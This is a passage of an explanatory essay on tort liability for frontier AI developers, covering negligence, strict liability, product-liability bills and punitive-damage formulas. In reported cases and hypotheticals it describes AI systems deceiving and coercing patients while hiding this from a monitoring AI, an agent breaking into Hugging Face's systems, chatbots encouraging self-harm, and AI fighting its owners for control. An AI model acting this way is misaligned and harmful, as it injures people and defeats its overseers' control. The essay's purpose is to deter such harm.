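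The clause would not by itself amount to strict liability, because the victim would still have to prove a breach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has run every worthwhile test and expects an erratic model to do $300 million of damage and $2 billion of good. No further precaution is worth its cost. Under the Hand formula, withholding the model would sacrifice more than it saved, so the release is not negligent and the people it injures receive nothing, whereas under strict liability they would be paid. The two rules would lead to the same result only if courts started to treat the injury itself as proof that the release was careless. Abungu wants to avoid this, and would have courts still examine the facts in detail at the breach and proximate-cause stages so that liability does not spread too far.

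### When the only precaution was not to release

The harm must also have been preventable, and sometimes the only way to prevent it would have been to keep the model off the market. Weil argues that negligence law is useless in such cases, because courts consider how carefully a defendant carried out an activity, not whether it should have done so at all. If a lorry driver takes a much longer route for the scenery and hits a pedestrian, few judges would let a jury call the choice of route negligent, even though the detour added danger for a trivial benefit.

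Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger could be careless in the same way, and doubts that jurors would accept "we could not have prevented it" as an excuse. In the suits over dangerously misaligned models that Ramakrishnan found, the developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none claimed that they could not have prevented the harm.

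This shows that courts can find a release negligent, but probably not that they often will. The Pennsylvania rule concerned a drug that was too harmful for anyone to take, whereas a frontier model may injure a few people and be useful to millions. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a leading summary of American tort law, also lets judges weigh wider social concerns before they allow a claim that merely making a product was negligent. A plaintiff has a better chance with the narrower claim that the company released the model too early, because a jury can compare the burden of waiting another month to finish the tests with the danger of not waiting.

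### The developer's own files

The company holds most of the evidence for such a claim. Its test results may show that engineers had seen the dangerous behaviour before release, and its safety plan may describe a precaution that managers later dropped. The plaintiff can usually demand these documents once the suit gets past motions to dismiss.

Kierans and colleagues believe that careful companies should welcome this, since thorough records help them show that they took care. They cite nuclear power research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation of governance can considerably reduce an operator's exposure to liability. The RAND primer warns that developers may increase their exposure if they neglect leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong safeguards against misuse.

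Ramakrishnan is less optimistic. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the company knew about the danger and that its model can cause the harm. Not testing may therefore be legally safer. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive, but regulators often force them to test. In theory, negligence law limits the advantage of not testing, because courts also hold a defendant to what it *should* have known. But a plaintiff can prove that only by showing what the missing test would have found. The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring here, because regulators inspect nuclear operators whether or not anyone sues.

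Ramakrishnan proposes to make victims less dependent on the files. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, that behaviour strongly suggests that the developer was careless. Under the proposal, courts would let the jury infer a breach from the behaviour alone, as they already do in some accidents that rarely happen without negligence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

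### Attempts to write the standard into statutes

California came closest to turning the scientists' condition into a specific duty. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train and certain modified copies of them. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, or comparably serious harm. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which companies feared would amount to a guarantee.

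SB 1047 would have directed courts judging a developer's care to consider the quality of its safety plan, whether the developer followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. It would not have given the hospital a new right to sue, because the state's attorney general would have enforced it. But it would have required developers to publish their precautions, which a plaintiff could have used in an ordinary negligence suit.

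Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill in a joint letter with Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, arguing that its demands were light compared with the risks. Opponents included OpenAI, Meta and Google. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in June 2024 that liability should apply only to particular applications of AI, not to the underlying models, a position that Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so would not cover a smaller model used in a dangerous setting. He did not object to the reasonable care standard.

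California has since passed narrower laws. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It mentions "due care" proportionate to foreseeable risks only in its introductory findings. AB 316 bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Arnold had told the senators in 2023 that "the model did it" was an untenable defence. Developers can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

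In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal kept the fault standard, with a broad duty of care that covered life, physical integrity, property and fundamental rights (quoted in Kierans and colleagues).

The main innovation was a presumption of causation. A victim would have had to show that the company breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the breach and the output unless the company disproved it. In the invented case, where the statistics leave the hospital at exactly 50%, this presumption could have decided the outcome. The Commission announced in February 2025 that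 it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the member states and the European Parliament. European victims of a careless developer still have to rely on national fault rules, which differ by country.

### The suits over chatbots

The first large group of negligence claims against developers of general-purpose models concerns chatbots' conversations with users. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims and held that the chatbot was a product under product liability law, but it did not decide whether the company was liable. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case together with four related ones, so no jury decided whether the death had been foreseeable or preventable.

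The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the complaint addresses both parts of the scientists' condition. Safety staff had asked for more time to test GPT-4o, which is relevant to whether the harm could be foreseen. The company allegedly compressed months of planned testing into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, which is relevant to whether the harm could be prevented. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also contended that Raine already had a mental illness, which is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death.

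Other families have sued over violence against third parties. In one case, a bank acting for a dead woman's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusion that she was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. The Miami Herald reports that the family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Relatives of victims of a mass shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI knew of the attacker's plans eight months in advance and did not warn the police. If they prove this, foreseeability will be easy to show, but they will still have to establish that OpenAI had a duty to act on what it knew and that a warning would have stopped the attack.

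In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, urging stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. A month later, Kentucky sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first by a state over chatbot harm to children. The letter may matter in later suits because a company that received it can hardly claim that nobody had warned it of the danger.

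On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The claims include negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, as Gold reported for CNN in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while falsely assuring users it was safe. To the extent that the suit is based on deception, a court could rule against OpenAI for what it told the public without deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Less than two weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of states, according to Bloomberg Government. It said it took the attorneys general's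 concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively with their offices.

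## Strict liability: paying without proof of fault

The $50 million safeguard in the hospital example still left a 1% chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage. Under negligence law, a developer that installed the safeguard was careful enough, so the hospitals bear the remaining risk. Strict liability would shift that risk to the developer. American courts already apply strict liability to a short list of dangerous activities, and some legal scholars and campaigners want courts or legislatures to add frontier AI.

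### From a flooded mine to the modern test

The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir above some disused mine shafts. When it filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded a mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. The engineer and contractor had been careless. The mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness in the ground, but they still lost. Lord Cairns approved the lower court's rule that someone who collects on his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth put it more bluntly, saying the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been". Cairns confined the rule to what he called a non-natural use of land. If water had gathered there naturally and seeped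 into the mine, Fletcher would have had no claim.

The modern American version is in section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because it would be severe. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where a serious accident is improbable if the operators are careful but would be extremely destructive.

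The rule covers physical injury and property damage, not purely financial loss, and only when the harm comes from what makes the activity dangerous. If a blasting company's lorry hits a cyclist on the way to the site, the cyclist has to prove negligence.

Section 20 shares the scientists' requirement that the danger be foreseeable but drops their requirement that it be preventable, so the victim need not identify anything that would have stopped it. Strict liability applies where a large risk remains despite reasonable care, which is also where a negligence claim is likely to fail. In October 2023 the scientists wrote that if advanced autonomous systems existed, nobody would know how to make them safe. That situation fits section 20 better than it fits the fault standard they asked for.

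Courts use the rule sparingly. Illinois's model jury instructions list cases in which judges refused to apply it, including one about the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Another is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), about a chemical that leaked from a rail car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. An AI developer could use the same reasoning. The more convincingly a victim shows that a known safeguard would have stopped the worm, the more easily the developer can answer that reasonable care is enough and section 20 does not apply.

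### How careful, and how much

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Negligence law controls only their care. A motorist who always drives with due care never has to pay an injured pedestrian, and so decides how far to drive by considering only the pleasure of the trip, even though every extra mile adds a little to the expected number of accidents. Under strict liability, the motorist would drive only when the trip was worth more than the expected payments to pedestrians.

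For businesses, the effect works through prices. Careful taxi drivers who owe nothing for accidents can leave their cost out of fares. Fares are then too low, people take too many taxi rides, and taxis hit too many pedestrians. If the drivers had to pay, fares would rise by the expected cost of the accidents and demand would fall.

For a frontier developer, the equivalent of an extra trip is another release. Suppose that releasing the model in the hospital example would earn the developer $60 million after all its costs, including the first safeguard. The remaining 1% chance of the worm amounts to $100 million in expected harm, so negligence law does not require the developer to buy the second safeguard for $150 million. The developer would owe nothing if the worm appeared, so it releases the model to earn the $60 million. The hospitals bear the $100 million in expected harm, which leaves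 everyone together $40 million worse off. Under strict liability, a developer with enough money to pay a $10 billion judgment would keep the model off the market, because its expected payments would exceed its earnings by $40 million.

The developer need not hold the model back forever. If six more months of research produced a way to remove the remaining risk for $30 million, the developer could release the model and still earn $30 million. A strictly liable company has much more reason to look for such a method than one that faces only negligence claims, because the latter owes nothing once it has taken the established precautions.

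Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, adds that courts cannot see many of the precautions people take or omit. A judge does not know how often a driver checked the mirrors, or how hard an AI company's tester tried to make the model misbehave. To apply strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Shavell sets causation aside here, which is a large omission for AI because the hospital would still have to trace the worm to this developer's model.

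Strict liability can also make victims less cautious. Shavell's 1980 article showed that when both sides affect the risk, strict liability leads victims to expose themselves to the danger too much, just as negligence leads injurers to engage in the risky activity too much. Even if careless victims lose their claims, careful ones still have this incentive because someone else pays for the harm. Shavell proved that no liability rule that depends only on the parties' care and the harm done can solve the problem for both sides. In the 2018 article he plays down the problem for accidents that maim or kill, since nobody counts on compensation for such injuries, but he concedes that this answer is weaker when only property is at risk.

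The hospital's ruined scanners are property. If its managers know that a developer will pay for them, they have less reason to keep the scanners off the internet. A court could reduce the damages awarded to a hospital that neglected its software updates, but it could hardly judge how many machines a hospital should connect. Still, the developer probably has more control over this risk than thousands of hospitals do, particularly if the worm uses a previously undiscovered flaw.

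### Weil's case for applying the rule to AI

In January 2024, four months before the scientists' revised paper appeared in *Science*, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. It also proposed punitive damages for harms too large to pay for.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for general readers, Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. A person whose neighbour's tiger bites off their hand can recover damages however good the cage was. But if OpenAI ran all the standard tests on a new model, and someone got round its safeguards and used it for an enormous internet scam, OpenAI would probably not be liable for negligence, Weil writes, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The scam clearly shows the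 gap in negligence law, but it fits strict liability poorly, because people who lose only money have not suffered the physical harm that section 20 requires.

Weil also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts are still working it out. Weil told Filan that a court would consider each step separately, so a company involved with the model would be liable only for negligence if its own step was not abnormally dangerous.

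The proposal gained a concrete case in the summer of 2026, when an advanced model that OpenAI was testing with few safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that such incidents are inevitable as companies experiment with agents that run for long periods, and that developers should pay regardless of the precautions they took. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, admits that the argument isn't "a slam-dunk" for anyone, since courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage. The stolen data were answers to a test of hacking ability, so Hugging Face would have trouble using the rule on the traditional view.

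### Is frontier AI in common use?

Some object that section 20 cannot apply because software is so widely used. Weil answers that the relevant activity is training and deploying frontier models, which very few companies can afford. The paper calls these activities clearly uncommon, "at least with current technology", in a passage that Weil later quoted in reply to a critic. The Future of Life Institute made the same argument to the Senate in 2024.

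This argument is persuasive for training but less so for deployment. As Shavell points out, the *Restatement* treats even a single company's activity as common if it is pervasive in the community. For example, a town's only gas company may have pipes under every street. Courts have sometimes found that operating a dam, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks were common activities. A model that people use in most offices and many homes resembles the gas network more than a blasting site, and a judge who did not want to extend strict liability to it could refuse on that ground.

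Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He argues that an activity dangerous enough to justify strict liability when one person does it is no safer when thousands do it, and that society then suffers the accidents more often. He found no such limit in the law of any other country he examined, including England, France and Germany, and traced the American one to the drafters of the first *Restatement* in 1938. His argument gives a legislature good reason to leave the requirement out of a statute, but is less useful to a plaintiff in a state whose courts already follow it.

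Judges would also have to accept that the remaining risk is "highly significant", which Weil expects to be controversial. The Future of Life Institute relies partly on warnings of catastrophe from AI company executives. These warnings are good evidence that the danger is foreseeable, but weaker evidence about any one model, because an executive may fear future systems and still believe that the company's current product is safe.

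Weil's paper concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts are unlikely to do it by applying existing law mechanically. But Weil rejected the critic's claim that this was an admission that AI falls outside the definition. Courts would be adding an example to an existing category, which Weil described to Filan as a relatively modest request. But judges would first have to be convinced of the danger, whereas legislators can settle the matter before anyone is hurt. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers legislation because a company can respond only to liability it expects.

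### Benefits that the developer does not collect

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it may lead a developer to hold back a model that would do more good than harm, because the developer must pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives this as a main reason for preferring negligence.

In the hospital example, suppose the release would also bring $70 million in benefits to people who never pay the developer, such as patients who receive a drug sooner because researchers used the model. The release is now worth $30 million to society ($60 million plus $70 million, minus $100 million in expected harm). Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $40 million, so it does not release the model.

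| Expected result of release | No benefit to others | $70 million benefit to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Society as a whole | −$40 million | +$30 million |
| Developer under negligence | +$60 million | +$60 million |
| Developer under strict liability | −$40 million | −$40 million |
| Developer under strict liability, with a subsidy equal to the benefit to others | −$40 million | +$30 million |

Under negligence, the developer releases the model in both cases, though it should do so only in the second. A court that applied the Hand formula to the release itself could distinguish the cases, because it would count the $70 million as part of the cost of withholding the model. Courts seldom review release decisions this way, but negligence law allows it. Under strict liability, a court has no reason to consider the benefits of release.

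Weil and Shavell both answer that the government should subsidise the benefits and still make companies pay for the harm. Shavell's example is a blasting job that does $5,000 of damage and brings $1,000 of benefit to the neighbourhood, so the firm should face a net cost of $4,000. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces that result, which negligence would do only by coincidence. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on grants and tax credits for AI. He also expects that developers could often make their models much safer with little loss of usefulness, in which case liability would mostly lead them to do so.

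The answer is correct as economics, but it requires a great deal of information. To make the release in the example worthwhile for the developer, the government would have to offer more than $40 million, and to get every such decision right it would need a fair estimate of each model's benefits before release. Weil doubts that regulators know enough about frontier AI to write good safety rules. It is hard to see why they would be better at estimating its benefits. The developer in the example should face a net cost of $30 million. Without a subsidy, it faces nothing under negligence and $100 million under strict liability, so negligence comes closer to the right amount. If the benefit to others were only $10 million, strict liability would be closer.

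Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would apply strict liability selectively, depending on the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails this test because a market crash hits all customers at once and no adviser can prevent it. A worm that strikes every hospital at once is also hard to insure, which weighs against strict liability, but the AI developer can do something to reduce the risk, which weighs in favor.

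### Product liability needs a defect

Product liability is also called strict liability, and most of the bills legislators have introduced are closer to it than to the rule for dynamite. Weil told Filan that product liability is much less strict than it sounds because it requires proof of a defect.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect means that one item differs from the intended design, and the seller is liable however good its quality control was. To be liable on this ground, an AI company would have to ship the wrong version of a model's weights, which is not what most people worry about. A design defect usually means that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and deciding that requires weighing costs and benefits, as negligence does. The third kind is an inadequate warning, but a warning to customers does little to protect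 a stranger whom the model injures.

In the hospital example, the missing $50 million safeguard could count as a reasonable alternative design, so the claim would succeed or fail much as a negligence claim would. If the developer had installed the safeguard, the remaining 1% risk would probably not count as a defect, and the hospital would receive nothing. Product liability also requires a commercial sale of a product, so it would not cover a company that hurts someone while using its own model internally. Lawyers still dispute whether an online model is a product or a service.

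In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle that dispute nationwide by classifying AI systems as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or an unreasonably dangerous defect. This would make claims like those against Character.AI easier to bring, but a victim would still have to show that something was wrong with the system.

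A Rhode Island bill from the same year, by State Senator Victoria Gu, went further and would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. It would have applied only if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and the user neither intended nor expected it. The victim would not have needed to show a flaw in the design or in the company's testing. The bill suits cases where an agent goes wrong by itself, like the one that broke into Hugging Face. It would not help the hospital, because the criminal who ordered the worm intended the damage. The bill did not pass in the 2025 session.

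Europe has gone furthest in applying product liability law to AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people have a right to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. This gives European victims some of the help with proof they would have had under the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew.

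The directive keeps part of the foresight condition, because a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for a model with abilities that emerge months after release, although member states may remove it. The hospital could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property that they use solely for professional purposes. A patient who was hurt when the worm stopped a ventilator could bring a claim.

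### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, written for state legislatures to copy, takes up the dynamite rule and reserves it for disasters. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a frontier developer is strictly liable if its model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
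- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The $10 billion worm would qualify, and the hospital would not have to prove that the developer had been careless or the model defective. It could sue any one of the contributing frontier developers for the whole loss. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Businesses that only use or resell the model are exempt, and a contract that makes them cover the developer's liability is void. These rules address AI Now's complaint about developers passing responsibility to their customers, at least for catastrophes.

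The bill adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over any twelve months, even if they come from separate events. If there are 99, each family must prove negligence or a defect, but one more death would relieve all the families of that burden. A chatbot linked to many separate suicides could reach the threshold if courts accepted that it had caused them.

The bill may also apply more broadly than its sponsors say. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, frontier development counts as ultra-hazardous only when it causes a catastrophe. But the bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous under the state's common law, whether or not they cause a catastrophe, and it preserves all other claims. A plaintiff with a smaller injury could argue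 that ordinary strict liability now applies too.

The definition of a frontier developer is probably the weakest part of the bill. A company qualifies only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. The bill puts the number in brackets so that each state can choose its own. But the threshold measures only how much computation a company used, and better training methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less.

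How much this matters depends on how the limit is drafted. The summary applies it to each model, which would exclude any model trained with less, however dangerous it was. The bill applies it to the company, so once a company exceeds it in a single training run, every frontier model it controls is covered. But a newer company that reached the frontier through efficient training, without ever exceeding the limit, would not be covered, even if its model shut down a power grid.

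In its 2024 proposal to the Senate, the institute warned that a limit based on computing power alone could miss dangerous models as training methods improved. It therefore suggested strict liability above 10²⁵ operations *or* for any system of equal capability, and a presumption of negligence for less powerful models down to about 10²³. The ARCH Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and requires a model to meet a capability test as well. A state that adopts the bill could change it so that meeting either test is enough. After a catastrophe, nobody would need to count operations to establish that the model was capable of causing one. The threshold mainly helps companies know in advance whether the law applies to them.

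## Punitive damages for harms too large to pay for

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes only up to what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would save society an expected $1 billion, but it would save the company only $50 million (1% of $5 billion), because the company cannot lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $60 million, the company is financially better off skipping it.

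To get around this problem, Weil and the economist Robin Hanson have each proposed making developers pay extra for warning cases, which are smaller accidents that show a much larger one could have happened. The extra payment would be punitive damages, though its main purpose would be to charge companies for the risks they create.

### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that people with few assets take too little care and are too ready to engage in dangerous activities. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell's example of a judgment-proof company is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

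Negligence law reduces the problem somewhat. Suppose the $60 million precaution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the $5 billion company's expected payments fall from $100 million to $50 million, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the whole $100 million and the company buys it. But if the precaution cost $150 million, the company would skip it under either rule, even though society would gain $850 million.

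Ramakrishnan uses this point to defend negligence law. In the example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which gives the company's lawyers an argument for it when they advise managers.

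Ramakrishnan concedes that the problem is still severe under negligence law, because trials are costly and courts make mistakes. He also worries that a developer that has caused a disaster and expects to go bankrupt has little more to lose. Before it loses the lawsuit, it may rush out an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Shavell considered several remedies, including safety regulation, compulsory insurance, prison sentences and making parent companies pay for their subsidiaries. Governments could also require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out some firms that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, while its expected losses are only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A firm that could easily pay $100,000 might not have several million. Shavell did not suggest punitive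 damages, which would not change the incentives of a company that already cannot pay what it owes.

Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. Weil adds catastrophes that stop the courts from working, and disasters that kill, say, a million people, which would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. One of his objections to Anthropic's 2024 position on California's SB 1047 was that damages for such harms could not be collected in full. In a letter to lawmakers, the company had favoured deterring catastrophes by holding developers responsible for those that actually happened. Weil pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

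### Multiplying damages by the chance of escape

Economists already had a use for punitive damages when wrongdoers often get away without paying. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If *H* is the harm and *p* the probability that the injurer has to pay for it, the right total is

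total damages = H × 1/p

Suppose a careless developer's model helps thieves steal $10,000 from each of four people, and only one finds out that AI was involved. If the developer pays that person $10,000, it has paid for a quarter of the harm. Because *p* is one in four, the total should be $40,000, with $10,000 in compensation and $30,000 in punitive damages.

This rule ignores how badly the defendant behaved, which is the main thing American courts look at. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this conflict with existing law. They also warn that punitive damages may fail to punish the employees at fault, since the cost often falls on shareholders and customers instead. This objection is weaker when the aim is deterrence, because shareholders can replace a reckless chief executive and customers will buy less of a product whose price reflects its dangers.

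The multiplier is one divided by the probability that the developer pays damages. For extinction that probability is zero, so the multiplier is undefined, and a court has to collect the damages in some other case.

### Hanson's near misses

Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, suggested using punitive damages to address one particular disaster. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system improves itself so quickly that it overpowers its owners before they notice anything wrong. Hanson worried about this less than some others, and he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and cost little if it was low.

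He reasoned that a disaster needing so many things to go wrong would probably have many near misses. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control but lack the abilities to do great damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also work to avoid the disaster itself. Hanson would apply strict liability to these accidents and set the damages at

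D = (M + H) × F^N

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed extra sum and *F* a number greater than one, both of which policymakers would choose. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it worked on a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
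- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Suppose an AI agent deceives its inattentive owner and steals $10 million from another company. Four of the eight conditions apply (agency, deception, negligent monitoring and theft). If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, the damages are $11 million × 2⁴, or $176 million. If all eight conditions applied, the damages would be about $2.8 billion.

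Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the foom scenario, said that if governments enforced the rule worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." In a June 2023 forum reply, also called *Foom Liability*, the writer said they first saw the rule as close to a total ban on artificial general intelligence but, on reflection, preferred it to any pause or ban that seemed likely.

The formula's great advantage is that jurors count conditions and never have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But it counts every condition equally, and most frontier models now meet two of them by acting as agents and working on a wide range of tasks. If both conditions contributed to an ordinary accident, the damages would quadruple. The formula also doesn't remove the disagreement about risk, because people who think a catastrophe is likely will want high values of *M* and *F*, and others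 will want low ones.

### Weil's formula

Weil proposed in January 2024 that juries estimate the risk directly. He illustrated the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI meant to monitor it. The drug makes the patients seriously ill, and they sue.

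In Weil's hypothetical example, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Although the catastrophe did not happen, the company would pay for that risk through punitive damages of $20 million to each patient, on top of the $100,000.

Some warning cases have more to do with the catastrophe than others. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula that takes this into account:

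S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- *S* is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- *N* is the total expected harm from the uninsurable risks that the defendant created, meaning risks of harm so large that neither the company nor an insurer could pay.
- *C_P* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *C_T* is the total expected harm that the defendant could pay for.
- *E_P* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *E_P* is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
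- *E_A* is the average of this measure over all the harms that the defendant could pay for.

Suppose the clinical-trial system also had a fault in its billing software that overcharged patients and did as much damage as the deception. A company that stopped its systems from deceiving people would probably reduce the risk of catastrophe a good deal, so *E_P* might be 1 for the deceived patients. Fixing the billing software would help less, so *E_P* might be 0.2 for the overcharged patients. The average is 0.6. The deceived patients would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages and the overcharged patients one-sixth.

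The formula also needs a line between risks a company can pay for and those it cannot. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although he drew the line at $1 trillion in his paper. He would start with a low figure and let companies show they can insure more.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Ten trillion dollars is roughly the cost of a million deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. The expected cost is $10 million for the smaller accident and $1 billion for the catastrophe.

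If the developer is worth $50 billion and owes only compensation, it expects to pay $10 million for the smaller accident. For the catastrophe it expects to pay $5 million, which is its whole worth multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. Its expected payments total $15 million, while the expected harm is $1.01 billion.

To charge the missing $1 billion to an accident that happens only one time in ten, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages each time it happened, which is 100 times the compensation. Weil's formula gives the same answer. It multiplies *N* by ten, because *C_P* is $100 million and *C_T* is $10 million. *E_P* and *E_A* are equal and cancel out because there is only one kind of warning case.

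This works only if *C_T* is the harm expected before release. Weil suggests that courts could instead add up the harm the system has actually done, and his clinical-trial figures follow this method. In the example here, *C_T* would then be $100 million and the award $1 billion. Because the accident happens only one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay $100 million, a tenth of what it should. The method gives the right amount only when some warning case was almost certain to happen.

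The company must also be able to pay the award. A developer worth $5 billion would go bankrupt after the warning case, so its expected payment would be at most $500 million. The figures are much larger for extinction. Eight billion lives valued at $10 million each total $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. If a warning case had a 10% chance of happening, the award in each one would have to be $800 billion.

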